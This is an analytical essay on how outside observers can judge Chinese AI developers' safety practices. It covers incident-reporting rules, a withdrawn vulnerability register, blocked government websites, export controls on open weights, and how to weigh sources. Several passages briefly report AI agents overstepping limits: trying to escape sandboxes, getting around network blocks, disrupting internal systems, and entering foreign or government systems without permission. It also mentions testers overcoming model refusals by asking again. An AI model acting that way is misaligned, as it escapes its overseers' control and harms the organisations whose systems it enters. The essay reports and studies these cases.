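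These thresholds suit power cuts and data breaches better than AI incidents. DLA Piper's *New stricter and 4-hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025) defines an incident as an event that harms networks, systems or data and has a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. Software defects can be a cause, so an agent's behaviour could qualify. But an agent that tries and fails to leave its sandbox has harmed nothing. DeepSeek's agent brought down some internal systems, but the company probably had no duty to report that unless the failure spread well beyond its own staff. A test showing that a model gives good advice on pathogens isn't an incident. It is also unclear whether a Chinese developer would have to report an agent that broke into a foreign company, as OpenAI's agents did, because the known thresholds mostly concern harm within China.

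When the duty does apply, the CAC learns a great deal. The first report covers the systems involved, the damage, the likely cause and any vulnerabilities the attacker used, though a company that doesn't yet know the cause gets another 24 hours. Within 30 days of resolving the incident, the company must send a full analysis of the causes, who was responsible and what it has learned. Penalties are heavier if late, incomplete or false reporting leads to significant harm, and a company that responded and reported properly may escape punishment, so companies have fairly strong incentives to be honest with the regulator. Other laws can require a company to notify people whose personal data has leaked, but a sandbox escape might not involve personal data.

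Colville points out that the United States has no comprehensive federal duty of public disclosure either. He describes an Australian parliamentary inquiry at which OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised for the company's handling of agents that had accessed government websites without permission, and admitted that it should have told the Australian government sooner. But he adds that many Chinese labs have no whistleblower policies, and that information about emergencies of all kinds has become scarcer under Xi Jinping.

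### Z.ai's register of vulnerabilities

Z.ai briefly ran a public register of software flaws found with GLM-5.3. On 18 August 2026, according to noze, it recorded 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects, including 1,097 of critical or high severity. Only 53 had been disclosed and 2,383 were still under embargo, so outsiders could check about 2%. Clouditera, a security company, had submitted 56% of the findings, and a laboratory at Tsinghua University another 13%. The total is therefore weak evidence of what the model can do without expert help.

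Z.ai later took the register off its website, where it now says it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Colville reports that Z.ai had claimed to list only vulnerabilities that were already public. This claim is hard to reconcile with the embargoed total, unless Z.ai meant that it gave details only for the public ones.

China's main rules on disclosing vulnerabilities date from 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. Researchers who find a flaw in somebody else's product may not publish it before a fix is available, unless they have consulted the maker and informed the ministries in charge. They also may not share an undisclosed flaw with any foreign organisation or individual except the product's maker. Most of the findings on Z.ai's register concerned other people's software. Publishing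 a count of embargoed findings, without details, doesn't clearly break any of these rules, but a cautious lawyer might still have advised against it.

Z.ai removed the register and now refers readers to state databases, but official pressure is an inference. In one article, Colville says the episode shows that disclosure channels are at the government's mercy. In a shorter version, he says it implies that the government may stop labs from disclosing. The second wording is safer because the removal has several possible explanations. An official may have ordered it, Z.ai may have acted first to avoid trouble, its partners may have objected, or somebody may have realised that a list of projects with unfixed critical flaws would help attackers. Evidence that other Chinese companies took down similar lists in the same weeks would make an order much more likely.

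Whatever the reason, outsiders lost one way to track how quickly Z.ai and its partners disclosed embargoed findings. State databases list flaws by product, and an entry may not show that an AI model found the flaw.

### Records that used to be easier to reach

Foreign researchers lost access to several commercial databases in 2022 and 2023. *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) lists the company records database Qichacha, the financial data service Wind, and CNKI, the largest database of Chinese academic papers. In the spring of 2023, CNKI suspended many foreign universities' access to dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. The CAC had cited a cybersecurity review in CNKI's case. Aiqicha, another company database, displays a notice that laws and regulations prevent it from serving visitors from outside the mainland. Some platforms revoked foreign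 licences, while others began to require a Chinese phone number, which phone companies issue only to people who show identity documents.

Government bodies have also withdrawn figures and documents. In August 2023 the statistics bureau stopped publishing the youth unemployment rate after it reached a record 21.3%. The bureau resumed in January 2024 with a new series that left out students, so the old and new figures can't be joined into one series. Brussee notes that after a 2022 United Nations report on Xinjiang drew on Chinese government websites, officials took down several of the sources and later reposted them without the sensitive parts. The military procurement requests that CSET collected are no longer online.

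#### How many government sites are unreachable

The best measurement of blocked websites is Brussee's, from November 2025. He tried to open all 13,508 sites in China's official database of government websites from 14 places, using home internet connections. He gave every site three attempts of 15 seconds. A connection in Shanghai served as the baseline, because a site that also fails there is probably just broken.

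| Tested from | Sites that opened |
|---|---|
| Shanghai | 91.3% |
| Hong Kong | 66.4% |
| Taiwan | 64.9% |
| South Africa (best of the other places) | 49.7% |
| Netherlands (worst) | 46.7% |

Deliberate blocking accounted for a minority of the failures. From the United States, 8.3% of the sites (1,125) clearly refused foreign visitors, either at the server or by hiding the site's address from foreign lookup services. Another 39% timed out. Brussee traced one such request from the Netherlands, which entered China quickly, then bounced between Huizhou, Beijing and Taiyuan until it expired. Time-outs were most common in inland areas with weaker connections, not in Xinjiang or Tibet, where one would expect censorship to start. He therefore attributes most of them to poor networks, though officials have little reason to fix these because they lose points for leaks but not for sites that foreigners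 can't reach.

Some sites that timed out probably block foreigners too. Brussee says the total could be 10.5%, apparently by assuming that timed-out sites would refuse American visitors at the same 5.6% rate as all sites. That looks too low, because the 5.6% is a share of all sites, including those that never answered. Among sites that answered, about 9.6% refused, and applying that rate would bring the total to roughly 12%.

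California Insider's *China's Reverse Firewall* reported that more than half of Chinese government websites are "no longer accessible" from overseas. "No longer" implies that the sites used to be accessible, but Brussee had no earlier measurement to compare with. A 2024 think-tank report found about 26% of sites unavailable, but its sample was small and unsystematic, so the difference from the 2025 figure doesn't show a trend.

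Snapshots in the Wayback Machine, an American web archive, show when some Chinese government sites blocked foreign visitors. Anhui province has blocked them consistently since October 2022, and the Supreme People's Court has blocked them from its Chinese-language site since September 2023. The national legislature blocked them for three days in May 2024. Jiangxi province began blocking them in early 2025 and had lifted the block on its provincial sites by November.

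For people who follow AI, which sites are unreachable matters more than how many are unreachable nationally. Central ministries' sites are easier to reach than local ones, so city tenders and local pilot rules are harder to get than national policy texts. Losing access to sites in Anhui and its capital, Hefei, is a particular problem because the speech-recognition company iFlytek is based there.

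#### Why officials worry about public data

The official argument for secrecy is that harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined. An analysis on the website of China's state-secrets administration made this argument in 2018 and mentioned Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources. In 2022 the State Council called for preventing leaks of state secrets through "data aggregation", and four central bodies put similar concerns into regulations in 2024. Analysts who study tenders and job advertisements aggregate data in this way. But Brussee found no policy document that mentions blocking foreign visitors, and regards the link between these concerns and the blocking as circumstantial.

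People inside China face a more serious risk than a blocked page. Unlabeled information can count as a state secret there if it could relate to national security. A revised counter-espionage law, in force since July 2023, extends to documents and data concerning "national security and interests". In spring 2023, the authorities raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American investigations firm, and detained five Chinese employees. They also raided Capvision, which connected clients with Chinese experts.

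### The export controls and open weights

The draft export controls of October 2026 could close the source that outsiders have relied on most for testing, the weights themselves. ChinaTalk counts 14 outright bans among the 40 proposed items and 26 technologies that would need a licence. A large model's core technology, including its weights, would need one if the model met any of three criteria:

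- at least 10²⁶ operations of training computation. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached this, and the largest were at about a fifth of it
- at least 2 trillion parameters, which four Chinese models exceeded, among them Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max
- a place in the global top ten on a major ranking, which could be for overall performance, usage, training efficiency or even *anquan*

Weights that are already public are exempt, and foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps and APIs without a licence. New open-weight releases would get "automatic licensing". Colville reports that a ministry spokesperson implied companies could report an export and proceed immediately. No such procedure exists yet for technology, and for goods an automatic licence usually takes ten working days.

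Analysts mostly expect open releases to continue. Concordia AI headlined its brief on the controls "not the end of open weight", and Colville thinks the priority is monitoring. An opinion article in the Indian Express, *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall*, stresses that Beijing could later narrow or withdraw the automatic route. In August, Cheung and Wang (2026) had foreseen something similar in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*: basic models would be released freely, frontier models would undergo security reviews, and the most sensitive models would be limited to domestic use.

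If developers stopped publishing weights, evaluators would have to rely on APIs and could no longer remove a model's refusals or keep an old version for comparison.

The draft may also discourage disclosure, even if every licence is granted automatically. A developer that reports its agent getting around network blocks, as DeepSeek did in a paper, could be supplying evidence that its model falls under the proposed ban on systems that escape sandboxes. Companies near the 2-trillion threshold will have a reason to stay just under it or to stop publishing parameter counts. Developers that publish the most candid technical papers have the most to lose, though there is no sign yet that any developer has withheld a result for this reason.

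The interim registration system also creates new records. Exporters already have to tell the ministry who will receive a technology, what it is for and how secret it is. As with incident reports, these forms will inform the state about Chinese AI but not the public.

### Archives, libraries, partners and interviews

The easiest remedy is to save a page on the day one reads it. The copy should include the date, the original address and any attachments, since a tender's specification is often a separate file. Public archives help with older material, but their crawlers mostly work from abroad and are subject to the same blocks and time-outs as other foreign visitors. They also can't save pages that require a login.

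Translations can serve as a partial archive. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) translates the ministry's reply to American accusations that Moonshot had copied from American models, and it records the original's Chinese title, author, date (27 July) and link. If the ministry deleted the page, readers would still have the English text and enough detail to look for a copy of the original. Unless they found one, they could not check the translation. The archive is also limited to the documents that translators chose to translate.

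University libraries can still get much of the academic literature and hold older yearbooks in print, but their licences may leave out the categories CNKI suspended. About two-thirds of government sites are accessible through a Hong Kong connection. Some VPN services for Chinese people living abroad have servers on the mainland, but Brussee considers their security and reliability uncertain. Each locality blocks access in its own way, so a method that works for one site may fail for another.

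A colleague in China can open nearly all of these sites and will understand the documents better than most foreigners. But the colleague bears the legal risk and may not be able to judge it, since nobody can be sure which combination of public facts an official will consider secret. It would be irresponsible to ask someone in Beijing to collect military tenders for a foreign think tank. Partnerships are safer for published research and standards, where Chinese institutions want foreign readers, so they will mostly add to the sources that are already the easiest to read.

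Interviews are the only remedy on this list that can reveal budgets, cancelled models and private instructions, but they are also the hardest to check. The lawyers who described the CAC's filing process to Bit Wise contradicted each other, and they had less reason to distort the truth than a developer's employee talking about safety. It helps to ask about specific events, such as who could have stopped the last release, and to ask people from different companies separately. Staff who agree to meet a foreigner are probably more interested in safety than their colleagues, so their answers may make the company look more careful than it is.

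### Less access can look like less activity

Closure also distorts trends in whatever remains visible. An analyst who counts tenders every year is really measuring:

records found = records published × share the analyst can reach

As an invented example, suppose local governments published 200 tenders for AI safety tests in 2023 and 300 in 2026, and a foreign analyst could reach 90% of them in 2023 but only 50% in 2026. The analyst's count would fall by 17%, from 180 to 150, although the real number had risen by half. On Brussee's figures, just moving a search program from Shanghai to the Netherlands would cut the number of sites it could open by 49%.

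Analysts can correct for pages that no longer open by counting only sites that stayed reachable throughout the period, or by checking how much of a list saved in an earlier year still opens. If an analyst saved 400 notices in 2023 and can open 240 today, 40% have gone, and a search run today for that year would miss about the same share. The 60% survival rate does not apply to this year's notices, which have had less time to disappear.

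Neither correction accounts for selective closure. If officials hide sensitive records first, the sites that stay open will show a steady trend in routine purchases, without the change an analyst cares about. Comparing regions can help. A fall in tenders that appears only in provinces such as Anhui, which block foreign visitors, is probably a loss of access. If the same search from inside China also shows the fall, local governments are publishing less or buying less, and determining which requires a source other than the tenders.

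## Combining the sources, and how past judgments fared

Answering most questions about safety practice, such as what caused a fall in tenders, requires several kinds of source. Several weak signs can together make a strong case, but only if they don't all come from the same source.

Suppose an analyst starts at even odds that a developer has a team testing for severe risks. The analyst then finds three signs, each twice as likely if the team exists as if it doesn't. If the signs are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply:

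posterior odds = 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89%

If the three signs are newspaper stories that repeat one original report, only the original counts, and the odds are 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

Signs of a team count as independent here if they would not tend to appear together without one. Job advertisements and papers can still meet this test even though they often appear together, because a real team would tend to produce both. Three newspaper reports based on the same email fail it, because they would appear together whether or not the team existed.

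Often an analyst can't tell whether a later story is a copy. Let *c* be the chance that it is, and let *a* and *b* be the chances that a reporter working independently would run the story if the claim were true and if it were false. Then:

likelihood ratio of a later story = [*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*] ÷ [*c* + (1 − *c*)*b*]

With *c* at 50%, *a* at 60% and *b* at 30%, the ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.65, or 1.23. One original story and two such followers give odds of about 3 to 1, or 75%, which is closer to the result for pure copies than for independent signs.

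### Tracing a claim about standards

AllMind, a site with automated news summaries, has a page claiming that China is "actively and aggressively prioritizing AI safety". Part of its evidence is that China issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined. The page summarises *China is taking AI safety seriously*, an op-ed that Concordia AI carried in its newsletter. In a copy on Longterm Wiki that preserves the op-ed's links, the claim about standards links to Concordia AI's own 2025 report on the state of AI safety in China.

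The claim therefore appears on at least three sites but comes from one organisation's count. The count may well be right, since few groups follow Chinese standards as closely. To check it, an analyst would have to search the public catalogue of national standards and decide what qualifies as an AI standard.

The claim's meaning also changed. The op-ed refers to AI standards in general, which would normally include technical ones with little bearing on safety. AllMind treats the total as evidence of concern about safety, but that inference requires knowing how many of the standards deal with safety. Concordia AI itself found that the first national standards on AI security mostly concerned current harms.

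The op-ed links to official sources for two other claims, that China's national emergency plan lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks and that regulators removed over 3,500 non-compliant AI products. Neither shows that a developer tests for severe risks. The op-ed's claim that frontier-safety papers more than doubled in a year very probably comes from Concordia AI's database, so it can't independently confirm the growth in that database.

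### Intermediaries and their interests

Concordia AI translates policy, tests models, advises institutions and helps draft standards. In March 2024, it and CAICT invited companies to submit examples of good practice in managing frontier risks, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. It also hosted a forum at the 2025 World AI Conference, which it covered in the *Special Edition* of its newsletter.

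This access makes Concordia AI's work so useful, but it also gives the organization a stake in what it reports. It needs Chinese institutions to keep working with it, and its case for dialogue with the United States is stronger if China takes safety seriously. It has still published findings that don't help that case, such as the stagnation in Chinese models' safety against loss of control. Readers can rely heavily on its translations and article-by-article comparisons, but its general verdicts on China are better treated as the opinion of an informed participant.

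Foreign analysts have interests too. Australia's defence department provides a large part of ASPI's funding. CSET began with a large grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. SemiAnalysis sells research to investors and technology companies. CAISI tests Chinese models under President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that the programme is also meant to gauge the balance of global competition. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports CAISI's finding that DeepSeek lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. The finding may be correct on all four counts, but it is also the result CAISI's sponsors would have hoped for.

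Commentators sometimes mention Chinese safety practice only in passing. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* describes Chinese companies as having "much worse safety practices" than American ones, in an argument for restricting chip sales. Anyone who wants to cite that as a finding should first look for the tests or disclosures behind it.

The people who write about Chinese AI safety in English also work closely together. Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest wrote *Chinese AISI Counterparts* after a systematic review of English-language work by Concordia AI, Matt Sheehan and Angela Zhang, and their own searches in Chinese. Sheehan, Scott Singer, Saad Siddiqui and Gabriel Wagner were among those who commented on it. Singer, Elmgren and Guest then wrote the main study of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes. Guest also commented on *China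 x AI Reference list*, a reading list by Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025). Such cooperation catches mistakes, but it also makes agreement among these publications weaker evidence than the number of titles suggests.

### Does DeepSeek test for dangerous cyber capability?

To apply this to one developer, an analyst needs an exact question, in this case whether DeepSeek measured how much V4-Pro could help with a serious cyberattack before publishing the model's weights. With a vaguer question, tests of coding skill or forbidden content would also count. The ratios in the table are illustrative guesses.

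| Source | What it contributes | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Policy texts and standards | No duty to run such a test | 1 |
| Research papers | A detailed account of agents getting around network blocks | 1.2 |
| Job advertisements | Openings for engineers to train agents to find software flaws and to design tasks that measure performance | 1.5 |
| Tenders, CAC registers and stock-exchange filings | Nothing on this question | 1 |
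| Press report | An unpublished evaluation of frontier risks | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek's safety disclosures | General descriptions of testing, with no known cyber result | 0.7 |
| Outside tests | Refusals that testers overcame by asking again | 0.8 |

From even odds, these ratios give 1.51 to 1, or 60%.

The press report is the most direct evidence. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, relay a South China Morning Post story in which unnamed sources said that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. Chang and Hsiao say the evaluation covered dangers to public safety and social stability, which may or may not include cyberattacks. The article treats versions of V3 and R1 as DeepSeek's latest models, so the evaluation can't have covered the finished V4-Pro. At best, the report makes it more likely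 that DeepSeek regularly ran such tests.

DeepSeek might have a reason to keep the results private. Chang and Hsiao report that Sarah Sun, who heads a Singapore non-profit on AI governance, thinks American companies publish risk assessments partly to support fundraising, while Chinese companies avoid publicising risks because regulators and investors are less likely to accept a model that seems dangerous. If she is right, DeepSeek's silence is weaker evidence against testing, and raising the ratio for that silence from 0.7 to 0.9 brings the estimate to 66%.

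Other adjustments lower the estimate. The papers and the job advertisements probably both reflect DeepSeek's push into agents, and counting them as one sign with a ratio of 1.5 gives 56%. Ignoring the press report as well gives 46%. An analyst who started at 25% and kept the table's original ratios would end at about 34%. The evidence therefore barely changes the initial estimate, even though it comes from many kinds of source.

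British testers measured V4-Pro's cyber skills after its release. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assesses cyber offence as one of its seven areas, so a suitable method was also available within China. But outsiders still don't know whether anyone at DeepSeek ran such a test on V4-Pro before release, who saw the result, or whether a bad result could have stopped the release.

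The same exercise would give a much higher figure for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, because Z.ai published cyber scores and delayed the weights over cyber risk.

### Predicting China's safety institute

In their October 2024 survey, Elmgren and Guest identified five Chinese bodies as the most promising for foreign AI safety institutes to contact: CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, TC260, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University.

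CnAISDA appeared in February 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight members, taken from the association's website, and Tsinghua University names the same eight. They include four of the survey's five choices, if Tsinghua's membership counts as its institute's. The survey's list would have 80% precision and 50% recall as a forecast of the membership.

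That is a good result for a survey that wasn't meant as a forecast. TC260's absence is easy to understand because the association mainly represents China abroad. The four members missing from the survey's list were Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). Elmgren and Guest had deliberately left out most academic groups. CCID would have been hard to predict because it mostly serves industry and has little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues called it the most surprising participant and suggested it might provide administrative support or represent the development side.

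The survey was less successful with the new bodies that seemed to want official recognition. It mentioned safety institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, but DigiChina found neither on the list of members. The survey also doubted the importance of a separate "Chinese AI Safety Network", partly because its website was only in English, but so was CnAISDA's. An English-only site is decent evidence that a group is addressing foreigners, but it was a poor reason to doubt that the group mattered.

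Public clues to the association's name appeared five months before the launch. Singer and colleagues report that in September 2024 the scientist Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as a rough counterpart to the foreign institutes. The Internet Archive also captured a website with the same Chinese name that month. But several groups were then competing for the role, and the archived site named no people or organisations.

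### What people missed about DeepSeek

On 28 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) called the company "previously little-known". But information about it was already public. Its low prices had set off a price war among Chinese developers in May 2024, and ChinaTalk had published a translated interview with its founder, Liang Wenfeng, that November. In December, DeepSeek had signed the Chinese AI Safety Commitments and released V3 with a long technical report that estimated the training cost.

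Many observers were surprised anyway, probably because they were watching other companies and other kinds of sources. DeepSeek had no stock-exchange filings. CAICT's first round of safety tests in 2024 covered eight models, none of them DeepSeek's. The best evidence was in technical papers, which people who follow policy and company news don't usually read. American export controls had also given people reason to expect Chinese developers to fall further behind.

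Expert opinion had been similar. According to Wagner and colleagues, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in 2023 by Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, argued that the gap between Chinese and Western models was larger than Western observers might expect. That may have been true in 2023, but it was misleading by January 2025. DeepSeek and Moonshot had by then released reasoning models that, according to the Carnegie Endowment, competed on a range of benchmarks with o1, which OpenAI had first released only a few months earlier.

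Some analysts then went too far in the other direction. Wagner and colleagues summarise a 2025 ChinaTalk article in which Lennart Heim, a specialist in computing power, predicted that China would match American AI capabilities that year. The prediction was wrong on the best available measure of cyber capability, since British testers found that leading open-weight models were at least six months behind for most of 2025.

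Heim had also argued that America would keep a large advantage in total computing power, and that prediction has held up much better. In remarks to investors that leaked in July 2026, Liang said he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model but that Huawei could supply only 16,000. Transformer reports that he expected Huawei's capacity shortage to last at least three years.

#### A misreading of the Third Plenum

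The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) called the decision of the Party's July 2024 Third Plenum, a meeting of senior officials, the "clearest signal yet" that Xi took fears of catastrophe from AI seriously. It also said the plenum's call for monitoring AI safety referred to the technology's potential to endanger humans.

Singer and colleagues report that the Party's text set the goal of an AI safety supervision and regulation system and placed this among public safety issues such as pandemics and cybersecurity, but did not specify which AI risks the system should address. The official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. But a Jiangsu official writing in the *People's Daily* called for research on frontier safety technology. The decision may therefore have reflected concern about catastrophe, but The Economist presented that interpretation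 as fact.

The Economist added that the decision "may lead to new restrictions on AI-research activities". China's later rules have mostly governed products, content and exports. But the forecast gave no probability or date, so nobody can score it.

### Working rules

Analysts should write down in advance what would change their minds. For V4-Pro, an analyst could decide now that a cyber test result dated on or before the release of the weights would raise the estimate above 90%. A credible account from a former employee that nobody ran the test would lower it below 20%, and another general promise to red-team would leave it unchanged.

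In June 2025, Singer and colleagues similarly named that July's World AI Conference as an early test of CnAISDA's influence, to be judged by how seriously leaders engaged with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. Concordia AI reported that Premier Li Qiang opened the conference and that the association hosted its first plenary on AI safety. The government also released an action plan with detailed safety proposals, but it was unclear how anyone would carry them out. Whether the association passed is debatable, because nobody had defined what would count as passing. A better test would have named a specific result in advance, such as a ministry giving the association, by the end of the year, a budget for testing models.

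The record should also include failed searches, with the date, the exact terms and the sites covered. Elmgren and Guest published these details for their search, so readers can see a likely blind spot. They searched for two Chinese translations of "AI Safety Institute" and for the phrase "AI safety" (人工智能安全). None of these strings occurs in the association's Chinese name, which puts the words for "development and" between "AI" and "safety". Their description also gives the government's web domain as gov.cv, which belongs to Cape Verde. This is very probably a misprint for gov.cn, but a search that used gov.cv would have found nothing.

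A statement that was once true can mislead if it is undated. Z.ai told investors in its prospectus that it was the only Chinese AI company to have signed the Seoul safety commitments. Singer and colleagues, writing before Z.ai's listing, report that 01.AI and MiniMax signed them around the Paris summit in February 2025. Z.ai's claim holds only if it refers to the original signing in May 2024. An analyst who relied on the prospectus and recorded Z.ai as the "only Chinese signatory" without that date would be recording an error.

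Filing evidence about capability, rules and practice separately also helps. R1's abilities surprised people, and DeepSeek had signed the safety commitments a month earlier, but neither fact was evidence of how the company tested R1. An analyst who uses evidence from one file to support a claim in another should record the reason. For example, using the job advertisements as evidence that DeepSeek tests its models requires assuming that engineers hired to improve a model's cyber skills would also measure those skills before a release.
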